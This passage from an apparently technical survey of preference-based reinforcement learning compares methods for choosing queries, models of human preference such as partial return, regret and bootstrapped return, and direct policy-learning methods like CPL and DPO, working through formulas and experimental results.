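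Ni and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE, which chose its questions by entropy, on six Meta-World tasks. They used a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and ran each task five times. After a million steps, both methods averaged a 53% success rate. QPA was far better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and somewhat better at opening a window and locking a door. It was much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%) and unlocking a door (28% against 52%), and the two methods tied at opening a door.

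Random questions about recent behaviour thus did as well on average as questions from the whole history that the learner was uncertain about. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how questions are chosen, because QPA also changes how the policy learns and trains on shortened copies of the clips. But it suggests that researchers should test a selection rule against random choice from recent clips as well as from all stored clips.

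Driss and colleagues argue that an agent that asks only about recent clips of its behaviour can settle on a mediocre solution and never discover that the teacher would prefer something else. In their example, a navigation task, the first four answers favoured the upper left of the map. After 20 answers, the QPA agent was still there, while their own method had found a way to the region with the highest reward.

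### Clips that are easy to tell apart

Uncertain pairs may be hard for a person to judge. Ni and colleagues give the example of a clip in which a robot arm barely moves. The reward model may be unsure about it, but a person sees little to compare and may answer incorrectly. Their method, SENIOR, therefore ignores the reward model's uncertainty and chooses pairs by how the robot's gripper moves:

1. The program draws random pairs from the stored experience.
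2. It measures how crowded together the gripper's positions are in each clip, and keeps the 30% of pairs with the most spread-out movement.
3. It finds the main direction of movement in each remaining clip, and asks about the pairs whose directions differ most.

It measures the similarity of two directions by

$$d = v^0 \cdot v^1$$

where v⁰ and v¹ are arrows of length 1. Two arrows pointing the same way give 1, perpendicular arrows give 0 and opposite arrows give −1, and the program looks for low values. However, it finds the arrows by principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which the positions vary most but not which way the gripper moved along it. The formula alone therefore can't reliably distinguish two similar movements from two opposite ones.

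SENIOR also changes how the agent explores, by adding a bonus for states that are common in the clips the teacher has judged but rare in the agent's own experience. The large gains over PEBBLE described earlier (86% against 53%) come from both changes together. Ni and colleagues tested each change separately by adding it to MRN, a more recent method that chooses questions by disagreement. Each beat plain MRN on all six tasks, so choosing questions by movement worked better here than choosing them by disagreement. The query selection helped most with locking a door, and the exploration bonus with pressing a handle.

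On door locking, the full method reached nearly 100% success with 250 answers, while the others needed 1,000 or more. QPA is the closest comparison with chance, because Ni and colleagues had no baseline that chose randomly from all stored clips.

The experiments also don't test SENIOR's main argument, which is that its clips help because people make fewer mistakes on them. The teacher was a program that never made mistakes, even on clips that looked almost identical, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps because clips with more movement cover more of the states that matter. In a separate test, making 10% of the answers wrong hurt SENIOR's selection, but it hurt QPA badly too. A fairer test would make errors more common on similar clips.

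### Several agents in place of one

Driss and colleagues ran that kind of test with a simulated teacher that answers at random when the returns of two segments differ by less than a fraction ε of the larger one. With ε = 0.1, the teacher guesses between segments worth 40 and 37 points, but always answers correctly if they are worth 40 and 35.

They took the idea of a similarity threshold from B-Pref, but B-Pref's teacher would label the first pair a tie instead of guessing. The difference matters when there are few answers. Suppose the reward model gives one clip a 70% chance of winning, but the two are equally good. A tie pulls their scores together with a gradient of 0.2. A random answer is equally likely to push them apart with a gradient of 0.3 or pull them together with a gradient of 0.7, which also averages to a pull of 0.2. Over thousands of answers, the guesses would have much the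 same effect as ties. With a few dozen, the model may fit the individual guesses.

According to Driss and colleagues, the underlying problem is that one agent produces clips that are too alike, so no selection rule has good material to work with. Their method, PB², trains three agents that share a reward model. One of them, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus for being recognisable:

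$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r(s, a) + \lambda \ln q(i \mid s)$$

Here q is the probability that a separate network, given only the state s, assigns to agent i. If q is 0.9, the second term is −0.11λ. If the network assigns equal probability to three agents, q is 1/3 and the term is −1.10λ. With λ = 0.5, as in the navigation tasks, an agent that is 90% identifiable from its state therefore gets about half a point more per step than one that is indistinguishable from the other two.

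An agent gets the bonus only while its return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's. This keeps it from differing in ways the teacher has already shown he dislikes. After each update of the reward model, the program suspends the bonus until the agents have adapted. The teacher then compares clips from different agents.

On simulated walking tasks, with ten runs each, PB² outperformed QPA only when the teacher had trouble with similar clips. With such a teacher (ε = 0.1), PB² reached a return of about 750 on a two-legged walker, against about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well.

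Driss and colleagues also tried two navigation tasks with very few answers and five runs each. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better:

| Task | Answers | PB² | Three agents, no bonus | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 | −321 | −406 | −324 |
| | 6 | −141 | −168 | −285 | −156 |
| | 8 | −179 | −214 | −235 | −196 |
| | 10 | −127 | −116 | −112 | −165 |
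| PointMaze | 8 | 19 | 30 | 31 | 33 |
| | 12 | 85 | 73 | 64 | 81 |
| | 16 | 132 | 118 | 116 | 91 |
| | 20 | 146 | 107 | 111 | 98 |

PB² had the best mean in six of the eight rows and the worst in one. Its lead with four answers is large, but most of the other differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Driss and colleagues emphasise the improvement over QPA, which is up to 50% in 2D navigation. With six answers, the improvement over PEBBLE is only about 10%.

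The column without a bonus tests whether the reward models represented the real uncertainty about the teacher's wishes. Each of the three agents had its own reward model, trained on the same answers. If the models had represented that uncertainty, the agents should have behaved differently even without a bonus. On the walking tasks, they did no better than QPA, which doesn't use uncertainty. Driss and colleagues conclude that the reward models had become too similar to represent the uncertainty about the teacher's wishes.

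This plausibly explains the failures in 2017, since Christiano's program also used three networks. But it doesn't explain B-Pref's result, where disagreement among three similar networks did beat random choice. The networks may differ enough to rank questions on some tasks, but not enough to produce varied behaviour.

### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

A program can also use its uncertainty to decide what the agent does, which changes the clips available for questions. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called RUNE, which gives the agent

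$$r_{\text{total}} = \text{mean}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3) + \beta_t \cdot \text{sd}(\hat r_1, \hat r_2, \hat r_3)$$

where the three values are the scores from separate reward models and sd is their standard deviation. If the models score a step at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.24. The weight β starts at 0.05, so the bonus is only 0.012, and it shrinks as training goes on. Still, the bonus applies at every step, so it can tip the balance between actions with nearly equal scores.

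Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and five runs per task. They tested each task with a full budget of 1,000 to 10,000 answers and with half of it:

| Task | PEBBLE, full budget | PEBBLE, half | With RUNE, full budget | With RUNE, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 98% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
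| Door Unlock | 66% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| Door Open | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Door Close | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Window Close | 94% | 86% | 100% | 99% |

RUNE has an average success rate of 95% with half the answers, and PEBBLE has 90% with all of them. A single run can account for much of a difference this small. Several of the 80% results have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what five runs give if four always succeed and one always fails.

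Liang and colleagues also tried exploration bonuses that don't depend on the teacher's feedback, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. These also sped up learning, though less than RUNE did. On the door-opening task, RUNE's reward model was closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's, as one would expect if exploration produces more informative clips.

Liang and colleagues changed only the behaviour that the program could choose to ask about. They used PEBBLE's disagreement criterion in both arms of the comparison and didn't test random questions, so their result isn't evidence that choosing questions beats asking at random.

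Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine uncertainty about the teacher with uncertainty about the environment. Their program learns to predict what each action will lead to, and imagines many short plans before every step. It scores a plan of H steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(\mu_r + \lambda_r \sigma_r + \lambda_d \sigma_d\right) + \gamma^H \left(\mu_q + \lambda_q \sigma_q\right)$$

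The μ terms are the predicted reward of each step and the predicted value of what comes after the plan ends. The σ terms are the program's uncertainty about the reward, where the action leads and that later value. The program adjusts the weights λ as it learns.

Suppose one plan has a predicted total of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a predicted total of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 2. With a single weight of 0.5 on uncertainty, the plans score 5.25 and 5.5, so the agent tries the less certain one. It carries out only the first action and then plans again. Once the teacher's budget runs out, a learned policy takes over, since exploration can no longer lead to new answers.

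When choosing queries, UBP2 favours pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Like APRIL's expected utility of selection, this favours behaviour the teacher may like. UBP2 also ranks candidates from all recorded experience, whereas B-Pref's schemes pick from a random batch.

Nabail and colleagues report that, with a simulated teacher on Meta-World tasks, UBP2 succeeded earlier on most tasks than methods that don't plan, including RUNE. They also report that it did better than planning with predicted return alone, or with uncertainty about only one of the three quantities. These results support optimistic planning, but they are weaker evidence about the choice of questions, because the planner also determines which clips are available to ask about.

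### Do the gains hold up when other groups run the methods?

Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so results from other groups are more convincing. Ni's and Driss's teams both ran PEBBLE, QPA and RUNE as baselines for their own methods, and neither team had an obvious reason to favour one of the three.

Ni and colleagues found a smaller benefit from RUNE than its developers did. RUNE's average success rate on their six tasks was 60%, against 53% for PEBBLE. It was much better at opening a window (60% against 20%) but worse at locking a door (54% against 82%). It helped more when they combined it with MRN, raising the average from 54% to 70%. A map of where the robot went during the door-locking task showed that, with RUNE, it did not clearly favour the area around the lock. They argue that RUNE steers the robot towards uncertainty whether or not that uncertainty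 concerns the task.

In the navigation experiments by Driss and colleagues, RUNE had a lower mean return than PEBBLE at six of the eight budgets. With only 4 to 20 answers, the reward models have so little data that the differences between them may come mostly from their random starting weights.

QPA's ranking also changed with the budget. In both navigation tasks it did worse than PEBBLE with the two smallest budgets and better with the largest. In 2D navigation, QPA averaged −406 with four answers, against −324 for PEBBLE, but −112 with ten answers, against −165. Driss's criticism of QPA would lead us to expect this pattern, because committing to the first few answers is riskiest when there are few in total. But each mean comes from only five runs, whose scores varied widely, so the pattern needs further testing.

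These repetitions are useful, but they do not replicate the original experiments, because their tasks and budgets differed. They also compare complete methods, and none repeats the 2017 ablation, which changed only how questions were chosen.

### What do we know about human answers?

Simulated teachers answered the questions in all the comparisons above. The human experiments of Christiano and colleagues can't show whether choosing queries helps when people answer, because the program chose questions on which its reward models disagreed, and there was no matching group with random questions. On most robot tasks, human answers were somewhat less useful than simulated ones. This way of choosing questions could be part of the reason, if clips that the reward models disagree about also confuse people.

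Christiano and colleagues report how long people took to answer the average question, but do not break this down by type of pair. If selected questions are harder, selection may reduce the total answering time by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of questions. For example, if a random question takes 3 seconds and a selected one takes 5, selection saves time only if it cuts the number of questions by more than 40%.

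People also don't answer exactly when a program needs them to. One contractor departed from the planned schedule on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and the agent's progress became irregular. A simulated teacher always answers immediately, so testing with one doesn't measure how well a criterion for choosing queries works when the clips are out of date by the time the answers arrive.

The best evidence from people comes from the smaller reward functions of the previous section. The studies by Bıyık's and Tung's teams show that the choice of question affects how hard people find it to answer. But every method in both studies used some criterion to choose its questions, so neither study measures the advantage over choosing pairs at random.

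### When has choosing helped?

Choosing queries helps most when random pairs are usually uninformative. In Wilson's mountain car experiment, many random pairs looked nearly identical, but in his bicycle experiment almost any pair showed which policy was better. A designer can check whether random pairs are informative by looking at a few dozen of them. If most have an obvious winner that the reward model doesn't yet predict, a selection criterion can't improve much on random queries.

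Choosing queries also works better when the learner can estimate its own uncertainty. This is easier with a utility function that has a handful of weights than with three neural networks trained on nearly the same answers. Even with a weighted sum, the advantage over random queries can shrink as the number of weights grows. In Akrour's artificial test, random choice caught up. For deep reward models, the direct evidence is mixed, with the Quadruped result in B-Pref favouring selection and the unnamed tasks from 2017 counting against it.

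Uncertain pairs are often closely matched, so it also matters whether the teacher can declare a tie. In B-Pref, such pairs were useful when the teacher had that option. In Driss's experiments, a teacher who had to guess did much more harm to methods that drew their clips from a single agent. An "about equal" button is therefore a simple precaution for any program that selects uncertain pairs.

The gains from SENIOR, PB² and RUNE come at least partly from giving the program better behaviour to ask about. For deep reward models, the available results favour improving the supply of clips over refining the formula that ranks them. Random pairs of recent clips from several distinct agents would be a hard baseline to beat for any new criterion for choosing queries, and PB² already comes close to using it.

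## Do people compare rewards, or how good the decisions were?

Most methods since 2017 assume that the teacher prefers the segment with the larger partial return, the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this describes people poorly and propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions were closer to optimal.

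### Two formulas for the same answer

Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, and they differ only in the score U that they give each segment. In the usual model, the score is the partial return:

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma} r$$

Regret also depends on where the segment starts and ends. Let V*(s) be the optimal value of a state, the highest return the agent can expect from there. If the environment involves no chance, the regret of a segment that runs from state s₀ to state s_T is

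$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

The first term is the most the agent could have earned from the start. The bracket contains what it did earn plus the most it can still earn. Less regret is better, so the score in the second model is the negative of the regret:

$$U(\sigma) = -\text{regret}(\sigma)$$

For example, suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and each step costs 1 point. In one segment it takes three steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes three steps away.

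| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Optimal value at the start | −10 | −10 |
| Optimal value at the end | −7 | −13 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The second predicts that 99.8% will choose the robot that approaches its goal. The same problem arises in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or football.

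Partial return can also favour the wrong segment. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost points by the end of its clip, so its partial return is lower.

When chance is involved, regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best action:

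$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Here Q* is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A* is the optimal advantage, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. Luck does not affect regret under this formula. A $2 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 pays out $1 on average, so buying it has a regret of 1 whether or not it wins. Under partial return, buying a winning ticket scores 98 points higher than not buying one.

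### What people chose on a delivery map

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the run. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also held a coin, which added 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracted 1.

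The participants first learned these rules, with the points presented as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. At these losses, the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, and the partial return model about 54%. Neither model predicts individual answers well, although ties lower both percentages, because the loss on a tie is at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts.

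A second analysis didn't depend on the exact formula. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, so they were evidently considering something that partial return leaves out.

The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers, found the best policy for each, and scored it on the true rewards. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model's policies were nearly always slightly better.

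This comparison gave partial return an advantage. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs solely to help that model, by including segments that ended early. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than moving at random.

However, the task was small, with a reward made up of six known features, and the van's moves had no random element. Without chance, a segment's regret is the amount by which it worsened the van's prospects. The study shows that people consider more than the rewards in a segment, but it can't show whether they would still favour a good decision that turned out badly.

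### What each kind of answer can reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model we would want people to follow. They proved that if people answer according to regret, unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments determine which policies are optimal, a property called identifiability. The learned reward may differ from the true one but leads to the same behaviour.

The proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. No other segment is ever preferred to a zero-regret segment, so the answers identify these segments, and therefore the optimal actions in each state.

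Partial return lacks this property in several situations. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose, where a loss scores −10. If a win scores 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win scores 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should not. A teacher who compares partial returns without error gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. A teacher who compares regret prefers the gamble in the first case and the safe option in the second, whether the gamble wins or loses.

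Under the Bradley–Terry model, the teacher makes fewer errors as the difference in reward grows, so the error rate could help the learner estimate that difference. But errors would be too rare for a realistic number of answers to show whether a win earned 9 or 11. The teacher would choose the safe option over a win only once in about 8,100 questions if a win earned 9, and once in about 60,000 if it earned 11.

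Short segments can cause the same problem even when nothing is random. An agent can quit immediately for −10 points or reach its goal in two steps. It should continue if each step gives −4 points (−8 in total), but quit if each gives −6 (−12 in total). In one-step segments, a teacher who compares partial returns always prefers the step, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10.

Preferences based on regret can determine a constant added to every step's reward whenever that constant changes which actions are optimal, while preferences based on partial return can't.

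In simulations on 100 random delivery maps, each model learned from answers that followed its own assumption. The regret model found near-optimal policies more often, however many answers the models learned from. Its advantage therefore doesn't require unlimited data, but it depends on people answering the way the regret model assumes.

### The price of computing regret

A learner can calculate partial return just by adding up predicted rewards. To calculate regret, it needs the optimal values for its current reward function, and these values change each time it adjusts that function. Calculating them exactly would mean solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after every adjustment.

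Knox and colleagues avoided this with an approximation. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features and prepared a set of policies in advance. For each policy, they computed the total of each feature it would collect from any state. A policy's value under new weights is then the weighted sum of these totals, and they used the highest value in the set in place of the optimal one.

For example, suppose that from one square, one prepared policy takes 10 steps and collects 4 coins, while another takes 6 steps and collects none. If the reward is −1 for each step and 2 for each coin, the policies' values are −2 and −6, and the estimate is the higher of the two, −2. If the learner lowers the reward for a coin to 0.5, the values become −8 and −6, and the estimate changes to −6 without any new training.

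The estimate is too low wherever the set lacks a good enough policy, and choosing the set is hard for complex tasks. Training was also slower and less stable than with partial return. Contrastive preference learning, a later method based on regret, avoids these calculations by fitting a policy directly.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Christiano's method and its successors have worked well with human answers, although they assume partial return and would be expected to fail if people answer according to regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

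In both models, a segment's score is the sum of its step scores, g. The step score g is the reward if people compare partial returns, and the optimal advantage if they compare regret. The learner fits g the same way in either case, so when people compare regret, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and then treats it as a reward.

In the example of the robot 10 steps from its goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot has to walk back. With these advantages as rewards, the most the robot can get in total from any square is 0, which it gets by always heading for the goal. This is also the best policy under the true reward.

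The same holds in any task, as long as the highest score in every state is exactly zero. The mistake can speed up training, since the score of each step already shows whether it was the right one. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated answers than from the true reward. But the training is unnecessary, because an agent with the advantage function only has to pick the highest-scoring action in each state.

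The robot can fail to reach the goal when the highest score isn't zero. People's answers may not determine the constant added to every score, so the learner might give a step towards the goal 1.5 and a step away −0.5. The difference is still 2, and the predictions are the same. But a step forward and a step back now earn 1 point in total, so the robot can pace back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal. With scores of 0.5 and −1.5, the same round trip loses a point, and the robot goes to the goal as before.

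Whether the agent tries to end the run therefore depends on the total score of the best loop, a path that returns to the state where it began. If that score is positive, the agent avoids ending the run, which is harmful in a task with a goal. If it is negative, the agent tries to end the run, which is harmful in a task that should continue indefinitely, such as patrolling a building.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that picked the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

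A partial remedy is to let segments continue after the run has ended, with the agent staying in the final state and earning nothing, which gives the learner a reference point for zero. This clearly improved performance and moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Subtracting the highest score in each state would remove the problem completely if people answered according to regret, but it could change which policies are optimal if they compared partial returns.

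Christiano's team removed early endings from their tasks, which may be one reason their method worked despite the mismatch. However, regret can explain only the results from human answers, because their simulated teacher compared partial returns.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to chatbots. Developers typically train the model to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, ignoring later rewards is hard to justify. If it is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct, because the score already accounts for what follows. The program is the same under either interpretation, and the paper reports no experiment on whether people think ahead when they compare replies.

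### When the segments start in different places

The choice of model matters most when two segments start in different states, as Christiano's clips usually do. It also matters whether people judge how well the agent acted or how well off it ended up. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model based on where the agent ends up. They add the person's own estimate V of what the agent will earn after the segment ends, which gives the bootstrapped return:

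$$B(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma} r + V(s_T)$$

Suppose robot A starts 10 steps from the goal and takes three steps away from it. Robot B starts 40 steps from the goal and takes three steps towards it. Each robot loses 1 point per step, and the person judges the distances correctly.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | Either, with equal probability |
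| Regret | 6 | 0 | B, 99.8% of the time |
| Bootstrapped return | −3 − 13 = −16 | −3 − 37 = −40 | A, almost always |

If both robots start on the same square, V*(s₀) is the same for both and cancels out of the difference in regret. Regret and bootstrapped return then predict the same answer, provided the person's estimates are right and chance plays no part.

A shared start also protects a learner that assumes partial return, because the learner can credit each step with the change in value from one state to the next. These changes add up to the value at the end minus the value at the start, and the starting value is the same for both segments. When the starts differ, the learner cannot account in this way for a person who prefers robot A simply because it is nearer the goal.

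Knox and colleagues tried a model that adds the optimal value of the state where a segment ends but ignores the value of the state where it starts. On their human preference data, rewards learned with the regret model did at least as well as rewards learned with this one. This suggests that people make some allowance for a bad starting position.

### What if the teacher misunderstands the environment?

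The regret model assumes that people know which decisions were good. Marklund and Van Roy consider this unrealistic for many tasks, since one reason to build an agent is that it may find better decisions than people can.

In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, so he prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes preferences reflect regret, and correctly models the left edge as a wall, can explain this preference only by inferring that he wants the robot at the left edge.

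A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions to the person's answers: the reward r, and V, the person's estimate of the return from a state onward. It can separate them because r counts at every step of a segment, while V counts only for the last state. The person's mistaken beliefs about what happens after the segment end up in V, and the learner then trains the agent on r alone. Because V is just another function to fit, the learner doesn't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward.

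Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal on a grid of 25 squares, one of whom believed that the edges were connected. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for so small a grid. The comparisons were deliberately difficult, because the two segments never ended on the same square. When all segments ended on the same square, V cancelled out and learning was faster.

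They also show that assuming people compare regret can produce a bad policy if people compare partial returns instead. An agent in a good state can stay there and lose a tiny amount of reward, or move to a bad state and lose nothing. In the bad state, it loses 1 point at every step. People who look only at single steps will prefer the move. A learner that treats their answers as judgements of how good the decisions were will infer that moving is optimal and send the agent to the bad state.

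The bootstrapped model is safer here because it includes partial return as the special case in which V is zero everywhere. But if people judge by regret and misunderstand the environment, all three models can lead a learner to the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), by Marklund and Van Roy, adopts the bootstrapped model but supports it only with theory and simulations. The case against regret is therefore a strong argument about its assumptions, but it includes no study showing that another model predicts people better.

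### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of looking for a better model of people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer. They used the same delivery task and compared each group with one that received no such influence:

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
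|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's partial return or regret on the screen | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach them, then ask about a different task | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

The first intervention proves that people can be influenced, but it is impractical because the program would have to know the true reward to display these numbers. The others would work in practice. In the wording experiment, the researchers replaced the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to compare partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to compare regret.

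Teaching people to use partial return made their answers fit that model better, but the rewards learned from them were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems described above. Even answers that fit the model perfectly can lack information the learner needs. Teaching people to use regret improved the learned rewards.

The different task was to fly a spaceship to Earth, with new rewards. People taught to use regret found it harder to concentrate than those taught partial return, which may be why the training didn't carry over. They also had less room to change, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. People in the original task rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, and the average was 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2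 for partial return.

These results support the regret model, but the groups were very small. The researchers also removed many participants for poor comprehension or inattention, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. In the teaching experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

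Another experiment added chance, so it could separate good decisions from good outcomes. The map had tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. Entering one was a good decision far from the goal and a bad one close to it, wherever the van came out. With 10 people per group, asking about decision-making didn't significantly move answers towards regret. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it unexpectedly moved answers significantly towards regret instead of outcomes.

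Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer. A learner would infer from comparisons of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing, and from comparisons of decisions that it shouldn't buy a ticket.

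## Can a policy be learned from preferences without a reward model?

Several methods since 2023 train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. Wilson's 2012 method also fitted policies directly, but it had to run every candidate policy in a simulator. The newer methods need only the recorded segments, because they use a formula that links a policy to the scores that would make it optimal.

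### Reading scores from a policy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy always takes the best action, so it shows which action is best but not by how much. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability, to the return so that the agent keeps trying other actions. The optimal policy then takes better actions more often:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

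Here A* is the optimal advantage, which now accounts for the entropy bonus, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 1 and the optimal policy turns left at a fork 80% of the time and right 20%. The advantage is −0.22 for turning left and −1.61 for turning right, so left is better by 1.39.

### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combined this formula with the regret model, in which a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages. Replacing each advantage with the logarithm of a probability gives

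$$U(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad L = -\ln \frac{e^{U(\sigma^+)}}{e^{U(\sigma^+)} + e^{U(\sigma^-)}}$$

where σ⁺ is the segment the teacher preferred and σ⁻ is the other one. The only unknown is the policy, so the program can fit it by ordinary supervised learning.

For example, suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. The policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and gives those in the other segment 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted chance of the teacher's answer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the other.

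Contrastive preference learning (CPL) also removes the unknown constant that could make a robot pace back and forth instead of reaching its goal. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so CPL can't raise all their scores by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function. With unlimited answers from a teacher who follows the regret model, CPL learns the optimal policy for the teacher's reward.

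With limited data, people's answers may not cover every action. Suppose there are three actions, and people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the score of the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

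### Direct preference optimisation for language models

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had already used a similar substitution for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers usually start with a model that writes reasonable text and penalise the trained model for moving too far from it. Call the original model π_ref. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the optimal policy for a prompt x and a complete answer y is then

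$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Calculating Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the remaining terms into the usual preference loss.

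If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 80% with β = 1, but only 53% with β = 0.1. With a smaller β, the model therefore has to move further from the original model to fit the same preferences.

Hejna and colleagues showed that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single step and both segments start in the same state. The value of the starting state then cancels out, so it makes no difference whether people compare rewards or regret.

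### Inverse preference learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward model in another way. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network Q to predict the return after each action. From Q and the value V of the next state, a program can work out the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

In the corridor example, a robot three steps from its charger loses 1 point per step. A step forward has a Q-value of −3 and leads to a state with a value of −2, so without discounting, the reward is −3 − (−2) = −1.

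Inverse preference learning (IPL) alternates between adjusting Q so that the implied rewards predict the teacher's answers and updating V to match the new Q. Finally, it trains the policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q is high relative to V.

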